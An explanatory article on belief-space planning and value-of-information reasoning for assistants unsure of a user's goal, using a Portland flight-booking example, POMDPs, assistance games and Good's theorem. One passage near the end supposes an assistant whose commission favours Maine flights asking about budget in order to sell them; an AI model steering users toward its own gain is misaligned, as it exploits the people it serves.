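# Belief-space planning and information-gathering by assistants that are uncertain of their user's goal

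## An assistant that must work out its user's goal

Belief-space planning is a method for choosing actions when the planner cannot directly observe something important. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possibilities, and rates each action by its effect on the world and by what its result will reveal. The mathematics comes from operations research, where a classic problem is machine maintenance. Someone must stop the machine to find out whether a part is worn. AI researchers later applied the method to robots that are unsure of their position, to spoken dialogue systems, and to assistants that are unsure what their user wants. For these assistants, the hidden variable is the user's goal, written θ.

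An assistant that is uncertain of its user's goal, such as a robot arm or a program that books flights, can act on its best guess, ask the user, or take some other action that reveals the goal. An information-gathering action is any action taken at least partly for what its result will reveal. Asking a question is the most familiar kind.

Suppose a user tells a travel assistant "book me to Portland", which could mean Portland, Oregon or Portland, Maine. The assistant doesn't know which one the user means, and gives Oregon a probability of 0.7 and Maine 0.3. Booking either ticket ends the task. The assistant loses one point for asking, because of the delay and annoyance, and it sometimes mishears the reply.

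| Assistant's action | If the user wants Oregon (0.7) | If the user wants Maine (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Book Oregon | +10, task ends | −20, task ends |
| Book Maine | −20, task ends | +10, task ends |
| Ask | −1; hears "Oregon" 85% of the time, "Maine" 15% | −1; hears "Maine" 85% of the time, "Oregon" 15% |

### From a known state to a hidden one

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task in which a decision-maker makes a series of choices and always knows the current state. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s, and a reward function R(s, a). The process is called "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy assigns an action to every state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the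 highest expected total reward. If the task has no fixed end, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the total stays finite.

Most methods for solving an MDP work through Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward of taking it once and acting optimally from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over the next states s′,

where V(s′) is the Q-value of the best action available in s′. If the assistant knew that the user meant Oregon, the Portland task would be a trivial MDP. Booking Oregon has a Q-value of 10 and booking Maine −20. Asking first has a Q-value of 9 (with no discounting), because the assistant pays a point for something it already knows and then books correctly.

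In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent no longer knows the state. The model adds a set of observations o and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation given the action and the resulting state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, presented the model to AI researchers and stressed that it does not separate acting from gathering information, since every action can do both. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way also loses time, and one that drives on and crashes also learns that the corridor is a dead end. In the Portland task, the full state consists of the booking status and θ, and the assistant sees only the booking status. Asking a question changes neither part of the state and only produces an observation.

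The numbers are modeled on the tiger problem, a well-known toy problem from the same paper. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the right door adds 10 points, and opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. Listening subtracts 1 point and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. The Portland version has a milder penalty and an uneven starting belief, and it ends after the booking, whereas the tiger problem restarts each time a door opens.

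### The belief and how it changes

When an observation o arrives after action a, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(θ) = P(o | θ, a) · b(θ) / P(o | b, a).

P(o | θ, a) is the probability of observing o after action a if θ is the true goal. The denominator sums the same product over all goals, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In a general POMDP, the hidden state can change between observations, so the update first passes the old belief through the transition function. That step is unnecessary when the goal is fixed.

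Suppose the assistant asks "Oregon or Maine?" and hears "Oregon". If the user wants Oregon, the assistant hears this with probability 0.85, and multiplying by the prior of 0.7 gives 0.595. If the user wants Maine, the assistant mishears the answer as "Oregon" with probability 0.15, and 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. The total is 0.64, so the belief in Oregon rises from 0.70 to 0.595 / 0.64, or about 0.93. If the assistant had heard "Maine", the belief would have fallen to 0.105 / 0.36, or about 0.29. Before asking, the assistant expects to hear "Oregon" with probability 0.64 and "Maine" with probability 0.36, and the weighted average of the two resulting beliefs is exactly 0.70. The same holds for any question: an assistant with a correct model cannot expect an answer to shift its belief in a particular direction on average. It can expect the belief to end up further from 0.5, or at least to depend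 on what it hears. The benefit of asking depends on the rewards, which the next section covers.

An agent that cannot tell states apart needs some memory. Spaan (2012), in the survey chapter *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two states that look identical. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent to the other state and earns r, while the other action does nothing and loses r. The correct action differs between the states. An agent that always repeats the same action succeeds at most once and then loses r at every step. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, so it loses r at most once, on the first step.

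The assistant can choose its actions using only its current belief. A full record of past actions and observations would also work, but it grows without limit. The belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that once the belief is known, no further detail about the past improves the prediction of the hidden state, and so none can improve the choice of action. In the Portland task, suppose that the assistant asks twice and hears "Oregon" and then "Maine". The two answers cancel and the belief returns to 0.70. Apart from the two points deducted for asking, this assistant is in the same position as one that has not asked, so the same action is best for both.

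The two answers cancel only if the mishearings are independent. If a bad telephone line garbles the same word each time, the history carries information that the belief lacks. Including the quality of the line in the hidden state fixes this. Spaan calls the belief a sufficient statistic "given an appropriate state space".

Replacing the history with the belief turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The assistant always knows its own belief, so the state of this MDP is never hidden. The reward for an action becomes its average over the belief, which is Σ b(θ) R(θ, a) in the Portland case. Kaelbling and colleagues noted that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answered that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities, so the average is the true expected reward. If the model is inaccurate,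 the average may be too. Beliefs form a continuum (with two goals, every number between 0 and 1), which is one reason exact planning usually takes too much computation.

### Goals that stay fixed and users who act

In a general POMDP, any part of the state can be hidden. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a narrower model for assistants, the hidden-goal MDP, in which the assistant can see the full state of the world but not the user's goal. Each episode starts with an initial state and a goal g drawn at random. The goal comes from a finite set, such as the dishes a person might cook or the folders in which they might save a file, and stays the same until the episode ends. The user and assistant take turns acting, and the assistant can normally choose to do nothing. All rewards reflect the user's point of view.

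The new component is the user's policy π(a | s, g), which gives the probability that a user with goal g takes action a in state s. This user model need not describe a competent user; Fern and colleagues require only that it give probabilities. A hidden-goal MDP can then be seen as a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, all with the same states. The assistant acts in one of them without being told which. Formally, it is a POMDP whose state is the pair (s, g), where the assistant observes s but not g, and g stays constant. Even this seemingly severe restriction does not make planning any easier in the worst case.

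Each user action is evidence about the goal. When the user does a in state s, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal g by π(a | s, g) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The assistant's own actions don't change the belief, because in this model they cannot alter the goal and they reveal nothing until the user responds. The same model can handle questions, since asking is an assistant action and the reply is the user action that follows it. Fern and colleagues ran no experiments with questions but thought that a little lookahead search would handle them. The 85% in the Portland task is therefore part of the user model, which here includes the chance of mishearing.

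The model makes some simplifications, which its inventors point out. The user has no memory and reacts only to the current state and goal, and the user and the assistant never act at the same time. Fern and colleagues regard the memoryless user as a convenience that richer user models could replace. The model also treats the user as part of the environment, with fixed habits, and this is harder to correct.

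### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled the user as a player in a game with the robot. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's reward function by watching the person behave as if alone. They saw two problems with this approach. A robot that watches somebody make coffee should not learn to seek coffee for itself. And a person making coffee efficiently is not teaching well, since a good teacher would point out where the spare supplies are.

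Their game, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, in a world whose state s both can see. The initial s and θ are drawn at random from a distribution both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players choose an action, see what the other did, and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions. θ can be anything that determines the reward function. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest that for a coding assistant it could be the set of tests the finished program must pass. Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, so the designer need not reward either activity separately.

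Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with office supplies. The user makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. In this example, the user's θ is 0.51, and the robot starts by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A user acting as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, raises its average estimate to 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to this user. If the user instead makes one of each, at a loss of 0.02, a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. A sensible user who knows that the robot is learning from their choices will therefore act differently from one who doesn't. The hidden-goal MDP can't represent this difference because the user's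 habits are specified in advance.

There are two ways to turn the game into a POMDP, and they serve different purposes. To find the best pair of policies for the human and robot together, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees all public information. The coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The hidden states of the coordinator's problem are the pairs (s, θ), so an optimal pair of policies needs only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. However, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. With 10 possible human actions, there are 100 rules for two goals and 10²⁰ for twenty. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has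 full information.

The other way is to fix a user model π_H(a_H | s, θ) and plan for the assistant alone. Laidlaw and colleagues, who credit the result to earlier work by Shah and colleagues, call what comes out an assistance POMDP. The construction goes as follows. The state is (s, θ), and the only actions left to choose are the assistant's. The user's action becomes a chance event, so the transition probability is

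P(s′ | s, θ, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), summed over the user's actions a_H,

and θ carries over unchanged. The reward is averaged over a_H in the same way. After each step the assistant observes s′ and a_H, and updates its belief by

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · b(θ).

The new state s′ does not appear in the update because it does not depend on θ once both actions are known. The same rule applies in the hidden-goal MDP.

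A solution to the assistance POMDP is a best response to the assumed user. It may not be part of the best joint policy for the user and assistant, and it may work poorly with a real user who behaves differently. Most practical work still uses this formulation because a single-agent problem is much easier to solve. Even the full game does not account for people and assistants often seeing different parts of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) treats the more general game in which each player has only its own partial observations.

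### Answers, behaviour and corrections

The assistant learns about θ from the user's answers to its questions, their ordinary behaviour, and their corrections of what it has done. It uses the same update rule for all three, but with different likelihoods. For an answer, the likelihood is the probability that the user would say those words given each possible goal, such as the 85% above.

An assistant can learn from a user's ordinary behaviour without having to ask a question. Suppose the user opens a map of Maine while the assistant is searching for flights, and that 30% of users bound for Maine would do this then, but only 3% of those bound for Oregon would. The assistant's belief in Maine rises from 0.30 to about 0.81, which is higher than it would be after hearing "Maine". The weakness of this method is that somebody has to supply the two percentages.

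A user's behaviour can also reveal less about their goal than it seems to. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes, A or B, out of blocks. At one point, a user who wants A has only one good move, placing a block at the side, while a user who wants B can equally well place it at the side or on top. The user places it at the side. If the robot expects users to choose evenly among their best moves, this action has a likelihood of 1 under A and ½ under B, so a prior b in A becomes 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 0.25 rises only to 0.40, and the robot goes on to build B, even though the user made the only good move for A. Assuming a more rational user would not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational one.

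Corrections tend to reveal more about the user's goal. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, an assistant helping to build a house in Minecraft makes the walls too tall. When the user breaks one of the surplus blocks, the assistant infers the intended height and removes the others. One broken block can be enough because people seldom destroy a block they want, so every goal that includes it loses most of its probability. Houses are also regular, so a wall that is too high in one place is probably too high along its whole length. Participants in the study specifically praised this ability.

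A user can correct an assistant's mistake only if it can be undone. In the Minecraft game, the penalty for a wrong block is one point, and the user can break the block a moment later. In the Portland task, the penalty for a wrong ticket is 20 and the episode ends, so the assistant has to do all its learning before it books.

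## What an answer is worth before the question is asked

In the Portland task, the assistant loses one point by asking. To decide whether an answer is worth that point, it has to estimate the value of information before asking. This is the expected reward of choosing after hearing the answer, minus the expected reward of choosing now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model assistants and traces it to a 1961 book on statistical decisions by Raiffa and Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Howard.

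### The value of one answer

Suppose the assistant has a single decision to make, and U(θ, a) is the reward for action a when the user's goal is θ. If it acts now, it takes the action with the highest average reward under its belief b:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summed over the goals θ.

If it asks a question q and hears the answer o, its belief becomes b_o and its best action is then worth V(b_o). It doesn't know which answer it will hear, so it averages over all of them:

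VOI(q) = Σ P(o | q, b) V(b_o) − V(b), summed over the answers o.

This formula leaves out the penalty for asking, which the assistant subtracts separately. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses "value of information" for the first term alone, which is the whole expected reward after the answer. It then compares that term with the reward of acting at once, so the decision is the same although the numbers differ.

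Booking Oregon at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and booking Maine is worth −11, so V(b) = 1. The easiest answer to value is one that is always right. Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, describe the source of such answers as a clairvoyant. With a perfect answer the assistant always books the right ticket and earns 10, so the value of information is 9. After the point for asking, the assistant ends up with 10 − 1 = 9, which is 8 more than it gets by booking at once. (The 9 appears twice only because booking at once is worth one point and asking happens to cost one.)

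The assistant mishears the answer to its real question 15% of the time. Each entry in the table below is the expected reward of a booking given the answer the assistant hears, multiplied by the probability of hearing that answer. The first entry, for example, is 0.595 × 10 − 0.045 × 20.

| | Hears "Oregon" | Hears "Maine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book Oregon | 5.05 | −4.05 | 1.00 |
| Book Maine | −11.45 | 0.45 | −11.00 |

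An assistant that books without asking must choose a whole row, the better of which is worth 1. An assistant that asks can choose the better entry in each column, which gives 5.05 + 0.45 = 5.5. The difference, 4.5, is the value of information, and it is half that of a perfect answer. Asking deducts 1 point, which leaves the assistant with 5.5 − 1 = 4.5.

A noisy answer can also make the outcome worse. Without asking, the assistant would book Oregon, so the answer changes the booking only if the assistant hears "Maine". With probability 0.255, the user does want Maine, and the answer turns a loss of 20 points into a gain of 10. With probability 0.105, the user wants Oregon and the assistant has misheard, so it replaces a correct booking with a wrong one and loses 30 points. The expected gain from the answer is the difference between these probabilities times 30 points, or 0.15 × 30, which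 is the same 4.5 as before. When the assistant hears "Oregon", as it does 64% of the time, it makes the same booking and has lost a point by asking. Asking improves the outcome in only about a quarter of cases, but it is still the right choice because the gain in those cases is so large.

### Why free information never has a negative expected value

In the Portland task, the answer has positive expected value. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value. He was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. If a probability is only a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, a bettor who knows one fact about a horse and a bettor who knows twenty can both have calculated correctly, so why should anyone prefer the second bettor's figure? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) presents Good's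 proof and several forerunners, including a 1931 paper in which the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson compared the expected gains of better-informed and worse-informed bettors.

The proof uses only the quantities in the table. The entry in row a and column o is f(a, o) = Σ b(θ) P(o | θ) U(θ, a), summed over the goals θ.

1. Acting now is worth the largest row total, max over a of Σ f(a, o), because for each goal the probabilities of the possible answers add up to 1.
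2. Acting after the answer is worth the sum of the largest entries in each column, Σ max over a of f(a, o). This follows from Bayes' rule, by which P(o) b_o(θ) = P(o | θ) b(θ).
3. Let a* be the action with the largest row total. In every column, the largest entry is at least as large as f(a*, o). Adding up the columns, the sum in step 2 is at least the total in step 1.

The two sums are equal only if one action is best whatever the answer is. In that case the answer cannot improve the choice, so its value is zero.

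Step 3 means that an assistant that hears the answer can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. In *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) use this argument for POMDPs, where the assistant has further decisions to make. They replace the immediate rewards with Q-values over beliefs, and the inequality still holds. They illustrate it with a milder version of the tiger problem, in which opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, opening the tiger's door gives 0, and listening is always accurate but reduces the reward by 1. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening one immediately has an expected reward of 50, and listening first has an expected reward of 99.

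Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page manuscript from the 1920s published long after his death, proved a version of the result differently, by considering how the value of the best action changes with the probability p of some proposition. For the Portland assistant, if p is the probability of Oregon, this value is the larger of 30p − 20 and 10 − 30p. Its graph is a V with its lowest point, −5, at p = 0.5. An answer moves the belief up or down, but the average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by the probability of each answer, equals the starting belief. On a graph that curves or bends upwards, the average height of two points is never below the graph's height at their average position. Hearing "Oregon" takes the belief to 0.93, where the best booking is worth 7.9. Hearing "Maine" takes it to 0.29, where the best booking is worth 1.25. The weighted average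 of these values is 5.5, compared with 1 at the starting belief.

### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists the assumptions that Good left unstated. Each of them can fail for an assistant.

The assistant must be free to ignore the answer and able to choose well after hearing it. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of Oregon, but the designer has added a rule that it must always book the city it hears. Booking Oregon at once is worth 7. Following the answer is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5, regardless of what the assistant believed beforehand. Asking would therefore lower its expected score by 1.5 points, even with no penalty for the question itself. The assistant can mishear the user, so the rule can make it book the wrong city, even though the rule may sound respectful of the user.

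The theorem also assumes that asking changes nothing else that matters. Skyrms illustrates this with an old film joke in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tells Abbott he knows it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. For a travel assistant, the equivalent is a cheap seat that sells while the user is typing a reply. The assistant can count such a loss as part of the cost of asking, and the theorem then holds for what is left. If the assistant omits the loss, the calculation favours asking too much.

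The proof also assumes that the user model is right. It uses the same probabilities P(o | θ) to predict an answer and to interpret it, so an assistant with a wrong model will still calculate that a free question is worth at least zero, even though the question's real average value can be negative. If the assistant heard correctly only 60% of the time but believed the figure was 85%, it would follow the answer and average −2, when it could have had 1 by not asking.

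But the assistant may not be certain what it heard. A speech recogniser may determine only that "Oregon" fits the sound four times as well as "Maine". *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to such evidence, which it represents as a set of likelihood ratios.

Philosophers have also found exceptions that depend on the theory of choice itself. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions. Skyrms gives a case based on Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected the player to take that box alone, and a second, transparent box holds a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what it is evidence for, so it favours taking only the closed box. Suppose the predictor offers a free look inside and remains just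 as accurate for players who accept. Players who look will take both boxes whatever they see, so accepting the look is evidence that the closed box is empty. A follower of evidential decision theory therefore refuses it. Good used L. J. Savage's decision theory, in which the chosen act does not alter the probabilities of the states, so the case cannot arise. The Portland task fits Savage's framework because booking a ticket is not evidence about which city the user had in mind.

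### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

When asking a question carries a penalty, the assistant should ask only if the value of information exceeds that penalty. Suppose the answer would be perfect, and let p be the probability of the more likely city. Booking that city at once is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20, and asking first is worth 9. Asking is therefore better when 30p − 20 < 9, or when p is below 29/30 (about 0.967).

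This threshold depends on the stakes. A right booking is worth D points more than a wrong one, and each question subtracts c points. A perfect answer gains D points whenever the first guess would have been wrong, or (1 − p)D on average, so the assistant should ask when 1 − p > c/D. In the Portland task, c/D is 1/30. If both rewards were a tenth as large, with 1 for the right ticket and −2 for the wrong one, c/D would be 1/3 and the threshold for p would fall to about 0.67. An assistant that was 70% sure of Oregon would then book without asking.

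Language-model assistants commonly follow a rule of asking whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level such as 0.9. The main weakness of this rule is that it ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues also object that designers have to tune the level by hand for each task and each burden of asking. A rule based on the value of information uses the stakes directly. To compare the two rules, they mixed a game of guessing animals, in which a correct guess is worth 1, with medical diagnoses worth 10. At the same degree of doubt, an assistant should ask more questions about the illness than about the animal, but a single confidence level treats them alike.

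Noise lowers the threshold. One noisy answer is worth 5.5 before the cost if the assistant follows it, so the assistant should ask once while 30p − 20 < 4.5, that is, while p is below about 0.82. Between 0.82 and 0.85 the answer could still change the booking, but the gain is less than a point. Above 0.85 it is worth nothing, because the assistant would book the likelier city even after hearing the other one. (Several answers together might still change its mind, which is a matter for planning over sequences of questions.)

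The Portland user certainly wants a ticket, but an assistant often doesn't know whether the user wants help at all, so it should also consider doing nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and offered to schedule meetings. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

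Suppose an assistant can either provide a service or do nothing, and the user wants the service with probability p. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants the service, compared with doing nothing, and let H be the harm of acting when the user doesn't. Acting is better when pB > (1 − p)H, so the threshold is p* = H/(H + B). If the assistant can also ask, two thresholds replace this one. Asking tends to be best between them because it is usually less harmful than unwanted action and less useful than wanted action.

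Suppose, for illustration, that the outcomes have the following values on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Create the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

Doing nothing is best while the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 0.25. Asking is best from there to about 0.89, and above that the program should create the appointment. If the program couldn't ask, the threshold for creating the appointment would be about 0.59. In this example, the value of asking equals the value of a perfect answer minus 0.1 when the user welcomes the question and 0.2 when they don't. Horvitz directly assigns values to the outcomes of asking instead of deriving them from the possible replies, so whoever sets the values has to account for noise in the answer.

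The thresholds move with the user's situation. If the user is absorbed in other work and each question does 0.2 more harm, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.67. If each question does another 0.1 of harm, the range disappears, and the program should either act or do nothing. Horvitz made the same point about unwanted action, which does more harm the more deeply the user is concentrating on something else, and less if the screen has room to spare. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so the threshold for acting is lower. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds themselves.

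### Value of information and information gain

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), summed over the goals,

and the information gain of a question is H(b) − Σ P(o | q, b) H(b_o), summed over the answers. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The formula contains no rewards. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise it for this reason, since a question can score highly on information gain without revealing anything that matters to the task.

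Suppose the travel assistant is now 90% sure that the user wants Oregon and has no idea whether they prefer a window or an aisle seat. The wrong seat loses the user 1 point. The assistant can ask about either the destination or the seat, and the answer will be correct.

| Question | Belief | Information gain | Expected saving | Saving after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window or aisle? | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.5 | −0.5 |
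| Oregon or Maine? | 90/10 | 0.47 bits | 3 | 2 |

Asking about the seat removes one bit of uncertainty, but the answer is worth only 0.5 points on average, because a guess would be right half the time and a wrong guess loses one point. Asking about the city removes less than half a bit but is worth 3 points, because there is a 10% chance that the answer prevents a 30-point mistake. An assistant that maximises information gain asks about the seat first. If it can ask only one question, the user is left with a 10% chance of flying to the wrong side of the country.

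The two criteria can also differ on whether a single question has any value. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of Oregon and can ask only the noisy question. The answer has an information gain of about 0.15 bits. But even hearing "Maine" would lower the belief in Oregon only to 0.61, so Oregon would still be the better booking and the answer is worth nothing to this decision.

The two measures mostly agree when the stakes are equal. If every question is about which of two goals the user has, gets a perfect answer, and carries the same penalty for a mistake, both measures rise as the belief approaches 50/50, so they rank the questions in the same order. Information gain needs no reward function, which is an advantage when the designer can list the possible goals but cannot say how bad each mistake would be, or when the same answer will be used for many later decisions that nobody has specified.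 But because there is no conversion from bits to points, a system that uses information gain needs a separate rule for when to stop asking, usually a limit on the number of questions or a confidence level.

### Should an uncertain assistant ask?

It may seem obvious that an assistant should ask if it doesn't know what its user wants. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The assistant serves the user's goal.
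2. It is uncertain what that goal is.
3. An answer is available.
4. The answer could change what the assistant does.
5. The expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking.

Together, these five conditions imply that asking is better than acting immediately. Uncertainty is one of them, but an assistant can be uncertain when any of the other four is false, so each condition needs its own test.

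Good's theorem holds for any reward function, including one unrelated to the user's interests. An assistant that earns the same commission on either ticket loses nothing by booking the wrong one, so the user's answer is worth nothing to it. An assistant that earns more on flights to Maine might value asking about the user's budget, because the reply would help it sell those flights. The theorem therefore supports asking on the user's behalf only if the rewards in the calculation are the user's own. Assistance games ensure this by giving both players the same reward.

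An assistant can also represent its uncertainty inaccurately. The Portland request is ambiguous whether or not the assistant notices. If it puts 98% on Oregon when the evidence supports only 70%, it values a perfect answer at 0.6 points and books without asking, which is the correct choice given its own probabilities.

The user may be asleep, busy or undecided, and the value of asking falls in proportion to the chance of getting an answer. If the user replies with probability r, always correctly, and silence reveals nothing about the goal, the question is worth 9r before its cost of 1. The assistant should therefore ask even when a reply is unlikely, as long as r is above 1/9. Horvitz designed LookOut to handle silence by waiting for a while, longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help, and then apologising and disappearing.

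Before asking a question, the assistant can check whether any answer could change its decision. If it would book the same flight whatever the user replied, asking only wastes the user's time. This rules out many questions that sound conscientious, such as asking the user to confirm something the assistant would do anyway. Only the available actions matter, so knowing that the user wants a morning flight doesn't help if the only flight leaves in the evening.

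Comparing a question's benefit with its burden on the user is the hardest part to settle, because someone has to value the user's attention in the same units as the task. Dong and colleagues define the burden as the time and effort that the dialogue demands, but their decision rule reduces it to a fixed penalty for each question. In one setting, the penalty is 0.01, or 1% of the reward for correctly guessing an animal. A fixed penalty is a simplification, because the fifth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first, and "Oregon or Maine?" takes less thought than "What matters to you in a flight?" Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the penalties, and count the effort of reading a question separately from that of writing an answer. Horvitz measured how long people looked at a message before opening their calendars and found that they took longer over longer messages,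 so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those. None of this work derives the penalty for an interruption from decision theory, which takes it as given. If a designer sets it too low, the assistant will ask too many questions, even though its calculations support each one.

The gain from asking also has to be measured against the best alternative, which may be better than an irreversible guess. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for the user correcting the assistant after it acts. Suppose the airline offers a free exchange, and the user always notices a wrong ticket and loses 2 points in arranging the exchange. Booking Oregon at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. Asking first is worth at most 9, even if the answer is perfect, so the assistant should book, although the exchange makes it no more certain of the user's goal.

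## How planning over beliefs decides when to ask

In the calculations so far, the assistant acts as soon as it hears one answer. In practice it can ask again, or do part of the task first and ask later. Belief-space planning covers these cases by valuing each action together with everything the assistant could do afterwards.

### The Bellman equation over beliefs

A Bellman equation defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. When the states are beliefs, the equation is

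V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(θ) R(θ, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ].

The first sum runs over the goals and the second over the possible observations. b′ is the belief after the assistant takes action a and observes o. Spaan gives the same equation for the general case, in which the hidden state can also change. If the assistant can see part of the world, such as which ingredients are on the table, V depends on that visible state as well as on the belief.

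The first sum is the immediate reward, averaged over the belief. It is −1 for asking, whichever city the user wants, and 1 for booking Oregon at a belief of 0.7. The discount factor γ is 1 in the Portland task. P(o | b, a) is the probability of each reply, which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. V(b′) is the total reward the assistant can expect from then on if it keeps choosing optimally. It allows for further questions, whereas the formula for the value of a single answer used a simpler term, the value of the best booking the assistant could make immediately after the reply.

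In the Portland task, let p be the probability of Oregon, and let p⁺ and p⁻ be the beliefs after hearing "Oregon" and "Maine". Booking ends the task, so no future value follows it, and the equation becomes

V(p) = max { 30p − 20, 10 − 30p, −1 + P("Oregon") V(p⁺) + P("Maine") V(p⁻) }.

The three entries are the values of booking Oregon, booking Maine and asking. V appears on both sides of the equation, so the assistant cannot compute it directly. One method, value iteration, first computes the values for an assistant that may ask no questions, then uses them to compute the values for one that may ask a single question, and continues allowing one more question at a time until the values stop changing.

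### Why the value function is convex

Kaelbling and colleagues explain the shape of V by considering complete plans, which they call policy trees. A policy tree specifies a first action, then a next action for each observation that might follow, and so on to the last step. One example is "ask once, then book whichever city you hear."

An assistant that follows a fixed tree makes no further choices, so the tree has a definite expected reward under each goal. In the Portland task, "Ask once, then book what you hear" earns 4.5 points on average whichever city the user wants, after subtracting the penalty for asking. "Book Oregon" earns 10 points if the user wants Oregon and −20 if they want Maine. The value of a tree at a belief b is the average of its rewards weighted by b, Σ b(θ) V_tree(θ), which is linear in b. Each tree's value is therefore a straight line when plotted against p. As p increases,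 the line for booking Oregon rises from −20 to 10, the line for booking Maine falls from 10 to −20, and the line for asking once stays flat at 4.5.

At each belief, the assistant picks the tree with the highest value, so V is the highest of the lines at that belief. With at most one question, there are six trees. Three of them never help, because the assistant asks and then either ignores the reply or books the opposite city. The other three give the lines just described. The flat line is highest between p = 0.18 and p = 0.82, and the two booking lines are highest outside that range.

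A graph that follows the highest of several straight lines can bend only upwards, so it is convex. To prove this, take any two beliefs and a weighted average of them. Consider the tree that is best at the average belief. Its line is straight, so its value there is the same weighted average of its values at the two beliefs. V is at least as high as the tree's value at each of the two beliefs, so the weighted average of V at those beliefs is at least V at the average belief. The argument works for any number of goals. With three goals, the beliefs form a triangle and V is a bowl made of flat facets.

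This holds for any fixed number of steps. If the task can go on forever, V is still convex, but Kaelbling and colleagues note that it may have infinitely many facets. With discounting, the value function for a large enough finite number of steps approximates V as closely as one likes. The number of trees is a bigger practical problem. There are 38 for an assistant that can ask up to two questions, 1,446 for three and more than two million for four, although most of them are not the best at any belief.

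Because V is convex, its average over the beliefs an answer could lead to is at least V at the present belief. The difference is the value of the answer, before subtracting the penalty for asking. This extends Ramsey's argument about a single choice to whole plans. The difference is zero if V is a straight line across all those beliefs, and it grows as the answers spread the beliefs further apart across a bend in V.

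An assistant can expect a lower score after learning the user's goal than it did while uncertain. If the right ticket to Maine earned only 2 points, an assistant that learned for certain that the user wanted Maine could expect 2 points, less than it expected while it was still 70% sure of Oregon. Convexity guarantees only that the expected score, averaged over everything the assistant might learn and weighted by probability, is at least as high as it would be without learning it.

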